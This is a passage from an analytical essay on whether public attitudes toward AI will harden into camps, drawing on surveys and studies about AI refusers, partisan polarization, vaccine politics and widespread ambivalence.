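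Refusers could form a lasting camp without being irrational. A person who objects to AI because of how companies obtained their training data may keep objecting for as long as companies obtain it that way, and still be open to evidence. An observer could distinguish this objection from a fixed moral identity only if the companies changed their practices.

### Refusal among the young

Refusal by young people would be especially good evidence for a lasting camp, because age and unfamiliarity can't explain it and they could keep refusing for decades. In Fortune's *3 reasons kids hate AI* (2026), Nick Lichtenberg cites a survey by the research company Numerator in which 57% of Gen Z non-users were not open to adopting AI, compared with 32% of baby boomer non-users. He concludes that older Americans are more open to AI than young ones.

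Firm non-users are probably still more common among the old, because the two percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that 19% of Americans aged 14 to 29 never use AI. If 57% of those non-users are closed to it, they make up about 11% of their generation. Among people aged 65 and over, 77% don't use chatbots, and if 32% of those non-users are closed to AI, they make up about 25% of their age group. These figures are rough because they combine surveys with different questions. Most young people who were open to AI have already started using it, so those who still don't are a smaller and more determined group.

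The people who still don't use AI seem determined not to. Gallup found that AI makes 59% of young non-users angry, compared with 18% of daily users, and that only 4% of the non-users feel excited about it. The share of all young people who feel angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year.

Even so, most young Americans who are angry about AI use it at least occasionally. Angry non-users make up about 11% of all young people (59% of the 19% who don't use it), or around a third of those who are angry. Anger had risen since 2025, but the share who never use AI was statistically unchanged.

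### How many people refuse

The highest estimates of refusal include people who only limit their use of AI. Kate Devlin, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues surveyed 2,055 UK adults in June 2026 for *AI: the growing UK pushback* (2026). King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use. But someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and keeps their medical records out of it is limiting their use without refusing AI, and some people who like AI also limit their use. Gen Z respondents were more likely than older ones both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

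Their most common reason was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for doing work the way they already do it (22%), neither of which is an especially moral reason. The share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose slowly, from 48% in October 2023 to 52%. Devlin and colleagues did not find a public split into clear "pro" and "anti" sides.

Other surveys get closer to refusal, but none of them measures it directly.

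| Group | Size | Why it differs from the number of refusers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK adults who deliberately limit AI use | 42% | Includes many users |
| UK adults who say they never use AI | 37% | Includes people without interest, access or skills |
| US adults "not at all likely" to use a chatbot in the next year | About 20% | Includes people who merely lack interest |
| Americans aged 14 to 29 who never use AI | 19% | Includes people who might start |

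The second row, from a December 2025 YouGov survey, sets a rough upper limit on how many people in the UK refuse AI. An Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), helps narrow that estimate. Of its 373 non-users, 40.5% didn't know about chatbots or couldn't use them. The other 59.5% stayed away by preference or because they saw no use for them. Of this deliberate group, 31.9% (19% of all non-users) had no interest at all in future use.

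If British non-users resembled Italian ones, about 22% of UK adults would be deliberate non-users, and about 7% would also have no interest in ever starting. Both figures include people who think AI is useless but not morally wrong. A reasonable guess is that people who refuse all AI on moral grounds make up under 10% of adults, perhaps well under. Many more people object morally to some particular use of AI.

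### A name and an organization

A small group can still become an identity camp if its members recognize one another. Refusers have started to do so, and Euronews (2026) describes anti-AI movements beginning to form, such as QuitGPT. When American screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023, their unions demanded protection against companies training AI on their work without consent or pay. But the unions were defending their members' jobs, which doesn't require anyone to give up chatbots at home.

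The closest thing to a common name for people who abstain from AI is "AI vegans". Georgia Tech's *AI Veganism* uses the term and draws three parallels between their motives and those of vegans. Vegans worry about how farms treat animals, and AI abstainers worry about how companies treat the people whose work trains their models. Both groups worry about the environment. Some vegans avoid animal products for their health, and some abstainers fear that AI will make them lazy or weaken their thinking. None of these reasons fades just because a product becomes familiar. Many of the abstainers are also students, who would normally be among the first to adopt a new technology, so they don't look much like laggards.

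Veganism is probably a better precedent than GM food for what the most committed refusers could become. Vegans have a name, a cuisine and an industry that caters to them, and these have lasted even though vegans make up at most about 4% of Americans. A refuser camp of that size could last for generations without dividing the country.

However, abstaining from AI may be harder than keeping to a vegan diet. A vegan can check food labels, but 70% of UK adults surveyed by King's College London said that avoiding exposure to AI would be difficult or impossible. Work makes abstaining harder still. A digital marketer whom the BBC calls Jackie Adams had resisted AI because of its energy use and because using it seemed lazy. She gave in after her colleagues started using it and her employer told her to cut her budget. Six months later she no longer thought it was lazy, though she still wanted to know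 how to turn off the AI summaries in her search results.

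## The view that political parties will form the camps

If AI became a party issue, the Democratic and Republican parties could serve as the opposing camps, and no new ones would be needed. Both parties already have leaders, money and tens of millions of supporters, many of whom dislike the other side, while people who refuse AI have a nickname and a few small organizations. Whether someone used AI would matter much less if attitudes followed party lines. For example, a Democrat and a Republican who both used ChatGPT every day could still disagree about data centers and regulation.

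### How voters learn what their side thinks

Most people don't have time to work out a position on AI regulation, so they learn what people like them think from elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other prominent figures. The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that a message changes someone's mind only if they receive and accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at recognizing those from the other side, which they tend to reject.

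Suppose an attentive Democrat hears 80% of what politicians say about AI, and accepts 90% of what she hears from Democrats and 20% of what she hears from Republicans. She absorbs 72% of the Democratic messages (0.8 × 0.9) and 16% of the Republican ones. An inattentive Democrat hears only 20% and is worse at telling the sides apart, so he accepts 80% of what he hears from Democrats and 60% of what he hears from Republicans. He absorbs 16% of the Democratic messages and 12% of the Republican ones. So when party leaders disagree, the most attentive voters move furthest apart.

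When leaders agree, attentive voters in both parties move the same way. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders of both parties backed the war, attentive liberals and conservatives tended to back it too. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war.

Party cues can also make people worse at judging arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes the design of a 2013 experiment by the political scientists Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, who gave people strong or weak arguments for and against a policy. They told some participants nothing about the parties' positions, some that the parties differed, and some that the parties were far apart. Without party cues, people favored the side with the stronger argument. When they thought the parties were far apart, they followed their own party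 even if its argument was weak, and felt more confident in their opinion.

### The nanotechnology experiment

People can also divide over a technology before any politician has mentioned it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan attributed this to cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. He and his colleagues measured values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualistic to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to respect authority and dislike restrictions on business, while egalitarian communitarians tend to suspect business of causing inequality and want society to restrain it.

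In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan and his colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Most had heard little or nothing about it. The researchers randomly assigned some to read only a brief description of it, and others to also read balanced paragraphs on its possible benefits and risks. Everyone then said whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

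Among people who got no extra information, about 60% of both cultural groups expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. Among those who read the same balanced paragraphs, the share was over 80% for hierarchical individualists and under 25% for egalitarian communitarians. Without the text, the groups answered alike because they had nothing to apply their values to. The text gave each group something to notice, such as a useful product or a possible poison.

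Kahan and his colleagues tested the "familiarity hypothesis", which resembles the view that refusal fades. Earlier polls had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, so support looked likely to grow as knowledge spread. Kahan and his colleagues found no evidence for this. The people who already knew about nanotechnology were disproportionately those whose values inclined them to like it.

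But nanotechnology never became a party issue. Companies put it in sunscreens and fabrics, and few Americans took sides. The experiment therefore shows how readily people could divide over a new technology, not that they will. Kahan later took up this difference in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), where he compared two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses. States added the hepatitis B vaccine to school requirements in the 1990s with little opposition. When the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) arrived in 2006, its manufacturer lobbied states to require it for girls, and many parents first heard of it through the political argument that followed.

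### How COVID-19 vaccines became a party issue

The COVID-19 vaccines are the strongest precedent for the view that attitudes toward AI will divide by party, because they went from an idea to a sign of party loyalty in under two years. Pew's surveys show the gap between the parties opening.

| Survey | Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | Would get vaccinated | 79% | 65% | 14 points |
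| September 2020 | Would get vaccinated | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| November 2020 | Would get vaccinated | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| February 2021 | Had been or would get vaccinated | 83% | 56% | 27 points |
| August 2021 | Had received at least one dose | 86% | 60% | 26 points |

Willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine fell equally in both parties in the summer of 2020, when many people feared that President Trump's administration would rush a vaccine out before the election. The gap between the parties then widened, mostly because willingness recovered about twice as much among Democrats as among Republicans. A majority of Republicans still got vaccinated.

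By late 2021, researchers at the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organization, found that party predicted who was unvaccinated against COVID-19 better than age, race or education did. In a 2023 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz examined deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio and found that, after all adults could get vaccinated, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. If party loyalty can persist despite a higher risk of death, a somewhat better chatbot is unlikely to overcome it.

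Party leaders played a more complicated part in this than the theory of elite cues suggests. Trump's administration had paid for the vaccines' rapid development. In October 2020 Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would take a vaccine that doctors recommended but not one that only Trump recommended. After the election, Democratic leaders promoted vaccination heavily. Trump got his shot in private, and when he recommended the vaccines at an Alabama rally in August 2021, part of the crowd booed. By then, Republican governors and television hosts had spent months attacking vaccine requirements, and even Trump, the party's most powerful figure, couldn't easily reverse the message.

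Trump's endorsement of the vaccine still had some effect. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink and colleagues (2021) showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement from either Trump or Democratic leaders. Those who saw Trump's endorsement reported vaccination intentions about 7% higher than those who saw the Democratic one.

Government vaccine mandates probably did more to harden the partisan division than to start it. President Biden announced a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers on September 9, 2021, after most of the gap had opened, and the Supreme Court blocked it four months later. The argument over mandates then spread to older vaccines. Pew found that the share of Republicans who thought schools should require the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, while the share of Democrats stayed at around 85%.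 The vaccine had not changed, but many Republicans had come to see vaccine requirements as something Democrats wanted.

Conservative and Labour leaders in Britain both urged people to get vaccinated, and no comparable party gap opened there. Zaller's theory would predict this, and the British case suggests that the technology itself doesn't determine whether parties divide over it.

### The American reversal on AI

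Something similar may have begun with AI, although the parties have already swapped places. The table shows the share in each party who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Pew survey | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | About 45% | 31% | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |
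| June 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on the gap given for that year in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Most of the other figures up to 2025 come from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Roser.

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 points among Democrats, so the national figure stayed at 52%.

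The total swing of 20 points since 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. If party groups are measured about as precisely as Pew's chatbot users and non-users, the margin of error for the 2026 gap is roughly 4 points.

The Republican decline happened before June 2025, and most of the change since then has been among Democrats. Roser notes that only around one in ten people in each party are more excited than concerned.

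Other polls suggest a larger gap on some questions. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said in September that the risks of AI are very serious. The gap was much smaller in a May poll by YouGov (2026), in which 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. Perhaps most Democrats and Republicans are concerned about AI but differ on how serious the risks are. The gap may also have widened over the summer, but we can't tell from these polls because they asked different questions. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so its figures deserve less weight than Pew's.

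Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in their opinions of AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also have growing gaps in the same direction. But 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, so Democrats don't seem to be turning against AI as a group.

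Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was the exception among the companies, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. That might explain why Anthropic lacked the advantage among Republicans that other AI companies had. But 2026 was its first year in the poll, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

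Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, analyzed a Gallup panel of workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference became statistically insignificant once they accounted for education. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more. The parties didn't differ measurably in their beliefs about losing one's job to AI through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026. If that gap keeps growing while use stays the same, party would be influencing attitudes toward AI more than use of it.

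### Four types of belief about AI

In July 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost published *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), which covers a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. The researchers surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom AI would help or hurt, for instance whether it would lower prices, improve products or replace workers. They argue that politicians can exploit a new technology only if voters already have some theory of who wins and who loses from it.

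The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who answer many questions in a similar pattern. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, names the four types they found:

- Complementers think AI will make workers more capable.
- Substituters think it will replace them.
- Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
- Uncertains don't know what it will do.

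Substituters were more likely to support heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration, while people with more hopeful beliefs preferred that the government help workers adapt. Borwein and colleagues concluded that beliefs about AI were already dividing voters along party lines and that politicians could easily use this division.

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) reported in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* that Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic. Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers. However, the team did its survey in November 2023, when Republicans were still the more worried party. By 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to hurt their own careers and wages (40% against 32% in the Axios Harris poll). The "looming partisan battle" of the headline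 may well come, but probably with Democrats as the more worried party.

That reversal doesn't refute the study, which predicted that politicians could channel people's beliefs but not which politicians would do so. It does suggest that the beliefs are only loosely tied to party. The Substituters' policies also don't fit neatly with either party, since Democrats are more comfortable with regulation and taxes on automation, and Republicans with limits on immigration. Retraining, the most popular response to AI job loss in the team's research, has support in both parties, according to Northeastern University. Magistro and two colleagues now have a grant to track these beliefs over two years, which should show whether individual voters changed their minds or switched parties.

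### How deep the division goes

A gap of 7 points is small for American politics. In a 2024 Pew survey, 85% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, a gap of 44 points. Based on Pew's 2026 AI figures, a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican have a 50% chance of differing on whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, and so do two random people from the same party. On abortion, the chance is 56% for people from different parties and about 37% for people from the same party.

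The partisan gap looks much bigger when a question mentions politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the issues tested, though the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were not much larger, at 75 or 76 points. Most people were presumably thinking about Harris and Trump rather than AI, but the result still shows how quickly opinion could divide if voters came to see AI as one politician's project.

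Some evidence suggests that the parties already form the camps. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats while Biden was president, but Democrats became the more worried party after Trump returned to office and promoted AI. People may be more nervous about a powerful technology when the other party runs the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar reversal in doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI. If this is the explanation, the gap should reverse again under the next Democratic president, whereas a gap based on lasting party identity would not.

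Republican and Democratic voters are closer on AI policy than their reputations suggest. Fortune (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 53% of Republicans and roughly 73% of Democrats said the government should do more to regulate AI. The gap of roughly 20 points is considerable, but majorities in both parties favor more regulation.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in five Republican-leaning states. They randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI. Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns to keep states free to regulate AI, and what people say about changing their vote is not very reliable. But the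 random assignment makes it harder to dismiss the result as an effect of who happened to answer.

They also showed people quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Of the respondents, 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works "against the working man", and 35% agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that the US should cut red tape to help its companies win. Because the speakers weren't named, respondents had no elite cues to follow. Repeating the experiment with the names included would show how much Republicans' opinions depend on which Republican is speaking.

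### Leaders who disagree with themselves

Zaller's theory predicts division when each party's leaders send a clear message that conflicts with the other party's, which they have not done so far. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have restricted state AI laws, according to ExpertFile's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Republican leaders failed twice in all to pass such restrictions, according to Toscano and Stone, and Trump then turned to an executive order. Democrats are divided as well. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a prominent AI safety bill in 2024, while some on the party's left want to halt data center construction.

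Trump's own statements in the fall of 2026 varied enough that a loyal Republican could cite him in support of either alarm or indifference about AI. On September 14 he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

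Lawmakers might divide even if voters don't. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and followed AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how each side defines the problem, which policy tools it prefers, which interest groups take part, and which part of the policymaking system handles the issue. For example, both parties might support a bill on AI and child safety but disagree over one on discrimination by hiring software, because the second resembles an existing dispute between them.

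### The 2026 midterms and other countries

AI played a larger part in the 2026 midterm campaign than in 2024, when it was "a total nonfactor", according to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*. Some Democratic candidates, such as Mallory McMorrow in Michigan, published AI plans. The industry also spent money. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes how Leading the Future, a $100 million pro-AI political group, made Alex Bores its first target. Bores, a New York Democrat running for Congress, had sponsored a bill requiring new AI safety standards, and the attack helped his campaign.

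The midterm campaign did not give either party clear ownership of the issue. In an NBC News poll reported by Smith (2026) in *Poll*, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and more voters than not trusted neither party to handle it. Democrats won the midterms, and Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried the result would slow data center construction, so investors, at least, thought the parties differed. But the win is weak evidence that AI moved votes, because the president's party usually loses midterms and voters had many other reasons to be unhappy with it. McGuire expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. If it is, that election would be a far better test of whether voters divide over AI by party.

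Politics also predicts attitudes to AI in countries with very different parties. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed surveys of over 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023, and found that education and political orientation were among the main predictors of fear of losing one's job to AI or robots. But left-right orientation is not the same as party loyalty, and in a country with five or six parties, AI's critics can be spread across several of them.

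How parties align on AI can be unpredictable. In Quebec, the pro-independence Parti Québécois proposed using automation and robots in place of immigrant workers. Magistro and colleagues warned in 2024 that American Republicans might adopt the same idea. If they did, voters who wanted less immigration would have a reason to welcome AI, even if they had feared in 2023 that it would take their jobs.

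## The view that most people stay ambivalent and no camps form

Most people may never form the fairly settled attitude to AI that familiarity, moral conviction or party loyalty would give them. They could keep using AI for some things and objecting to it for others, both hopeful and worried, without identifying with either side.

### Why most opinions don't come in packages

The classic argument for expecting most people to stay ambivalent is about politics in general. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), the political scientist Philip Converse asked how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. He called this predictability constraint. If someone's opinions are highly constrained, you can guess what they think of income tax from knowing that they oppose expanding Social Security.

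Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the electorate. The table gives the average correlation between their answers, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

| Correlation | Candidates for Congress | General public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Among domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Among foreign policy issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
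| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Unlike the candidates' opinions, the public's barely formed recognizable sets. Converse studied how people explained their views of the parties in 1956 and found that only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, while another 9% used one loosely. Many more, 42%, thought about which social groups each party would help or hurt.

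Converse argues that logic does little to tie opinions together. One of his examples is the Shakers, a celibate religious sect that prized labor-saving devices and built an early washing machine. Visitors expected them to dislike machines because they dressed plainly and withdrew from the world, much as the Amish do. People mostly learn which opinions belong together from others who present them as a package, and it is much easier to learn that two opinions go together than to learn why.

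Nobody has yet given the public a set of opinions about AI to adopt together. Disliking AI art does not logically commit a person to opposing a data center or objecting to software that reads X-rays. People who write about AI for a living may know which of these views usually go together, but most people have no reason to find out.

Converse also found that many people's opinions were unstable. When researchers asked the same people the same policy question about two years apart, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. This would happen if six of the 20 had a settled opinion and the other 14 answered at random, with about seven of them repeating their first answer by luck. Some of the switching could have come from vague questions rather than vague opinions, but people who change sides that often would have trouble forming a lasting camp.

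Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that Americans who moralized one application of AI tended to moralize the others, which suggests that opinions about AI are more closely linked than Converse would expect. But the study covered only a few applications of one technology, and members of a camp would also need to share views on regulation, jobs and schools.

### A test in 24 countries

If AI were joining an existing cultural conflict, people with different values should judge it very differently. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) tested this in *Conditional Values*, using provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asks people about topics such as religion, family and politics. The data covered 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples, including Canada, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria and the United States.

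They first used 243 survey items, leaving out the one about AI, to sort respondents into eleven profiles of people with similar values and social positions. They then looked at how the people in each profile had answered the question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity. If they had used opinions of AI to build the profiles, they would have been bound to find some whose members liked it and some whose members didn't.

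Among the 33,803 people who chose "good" or "bad", 57.4% chose "good". The share ranged from 49.1% in a profile of religious social traditionalists to 62.2% in one of secular people who were liberal about private life and put less trust in institutions. The profiles in between followed no obvious order. Three other religious profiles were at 60% or 61%, while the most cosmopolitan secular profile was at 54.1%.

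Differences between the profiles accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in people's answers. A person from the most favorable profile and a person from the least favorable have a 50% chance of disagreeing about AI, compared with 49% for two people picked from the whole sample.

Individual beliefs predict opinions of AI moderately well, even though broad cultural types hardly do. Flanders and Nungsari also trained a statistical model on people's answers to 287 other items. Given one respondent who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful single item was whether science and technology make the world better or worse.

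The way the profiles were drawn probably doesn't explain the weak sorting. Rebuilding them so that every country counted equally widened the gap between the most and least favorable profiles, but the profiles still accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

The study is weaker evidence about camps than its size suggests. Its profiles combine people from many countries, whereas camps form within a country, around its own parties and arguments. The model also left out which party people support. Fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country, so the data don't cover the events of 2026. The data are also provisional, and the final release may differ.

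The single question about humanity also can't measure ambivalence, because it had no middle option. People with mixed feelings had to choose a side or say they didn't know, and the main analysis excluded the 5% who didn't know and the 12% who had not heard of AI. The question also doesn't measure use, so adopters and refusers could be far apart within each of the eleven profiles and the study would not show it.

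### The social media trap

Social media is the best precedent for a technology that people use heavily without approving of it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that social media had 5.24 billion active users in late 2025 and that a typical user spends over two hours a day on it. It also cites a survey in which nearly half of young adults wished several popular platforms had never been invented.

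People might say this without meaning it, since it is easy to complain about Instagram. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested it with money. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to turn off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Each student knew that the researchers would later draw a random offer and make it only if it was at least as much as the student had asked for. Someone who asked for too much risked missing an offer they would have liked, so it was safest to answer honestly.

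The researchers then varied what other students would do. In one version, the researchers would ask all the other participants at the same university to turn off the platform too, and some presumably would. In another, all the participants there would turn it off together.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users, if they turn it off alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
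| Users, if others are also asked to | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Users, if everyone taking part turns it off | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users and non-users, if everyone taking part turns it off | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. These answers imply that, compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it and $79 worse off ($24 + $55) when everyone else uses it and they don't. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, even though they would prefer it did not exist.

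Among users who wished a platform did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned fear of missing out when asked why they kept using it. For comparison, students were asked the same questions about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% wanted to live in a world without it.

The averages hide a lot of disagreement. In the experiment, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform around. Oddly, the order reversed when the researchers asked whether people would prefer a world without it, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users saying yes. The researchers acknowledge that students may fear missing out more than older adults do.

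Even so, the experiment shows why heavy use need not produce a camp of defenders. Non-users were more hostile to TikTok than users were (83% of non-users would have paid to get rid of it for four weeks), but most people in both groups leaned against it. Restrictions also have support across party lines. By early 2026, 34 states and the District of Columbia restricted phones in schools, and a bill in Congress to keep children off social media had sponsors from both parties.

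AI could create a similar trap wherever people compete. A student who thinks chatbots are ruining her course may still use one because her classmates' essays have improved, and a job applicant may do the same. Counting such reluctant users as supporters of AI would be a mistake. But many other people use chatbots just to find something out quickly, and wouldn't care whether anyone else did. A version of the experiment with chatbots would show which kind of use is more common.

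### Mixed feelings in surveys about AI

Many people choose a middle answer about AI when a survey offers one, as Pew Research Center (2026) does in its question about concern and excitement. The figures below come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
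| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The middle group shrank by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT came out, and has stayed about the same size since. Its size may understate how many people have mixed feelings, since a person can be more concerned than excited and still be somewhat excited. It may also overstate that number, because the question has no option for people who feel neither emotion, and some of them presumably pick "equally" as the neutral-sounding answer.

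*From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) also contains evidence of indifference, which is different from ambivalence. It covers how people would feel on learning that AI had been involved in such things as a speech, a song or a news article. Reactions to all seven scenarios were more negative than positive, but many people had no opinion either way.

Outside the United States, feelings are more evenly balanced. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that almost as many people said AI made them nervous as said it made them excited. In many cases the same people feel both, so the similar totals don't necessarily mean that the world has split into two groups. Excitement is higher in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness is higher in Europe and North America. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also found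 a mixture of concern and excitement in 37 countries, along with pessimism about jobs and inequality.

People's answers also depend on what the AI would do. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) used the same June survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited. Most people (60%) were uncomfortable with using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Yet people were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks if a human checked its work. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. About half thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, about three in ten thought it could improve access to care, and many were unsure.

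This looks like case-by-case judgment, as one would expect if AI had not become a matter of identity. But national totals can't prove it, because there could still be one group that is comfortable with AI in nearly every medical task and another that is comfortable with it in almost none. Only the correlations between individual people's answers would show whether such groups exist.

### Worry about advanced AI

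Large majorities agree on questions about the future of AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released in September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). The question was only about whether AI "could potentially" do this, so the answers don't show how likely people think it is. The poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. When people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

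Many worried adults must be chatbot users. If 73% of adults are concerned about survival, then even if all of the other 27% used a chatbot, they would make up only 27 points of the 49% of adults who do. The remaining 22 points, almost half of all chatbot users, must be concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. By the same arithmetic, at least seven in ten chatbot users agree. These estimates are rough because they combine two polls taken seven months apart, but they are minimums, and the true shares are probably higher.

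Opinion about the pace of development is similar. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults held this view in late September, while a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

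People can hold these views while finding AI useful. In the same poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. Since 73% were concerned about survival, at least 7% of adults must have given both answers. A person who likes what a chatbot does for her today and fears what its successors might do is ambivalent but consistent, because the two judgments concern different systems.

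### Ambivalent or just negative?

American opinion of AI may be more negative than "ambivalent" suggests. Roser reports that in an October 2026 Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Roughly four in five chose neither extreme, as the ambivalence view would predict, but those with the strongest feelings were overwhelmingly negative.

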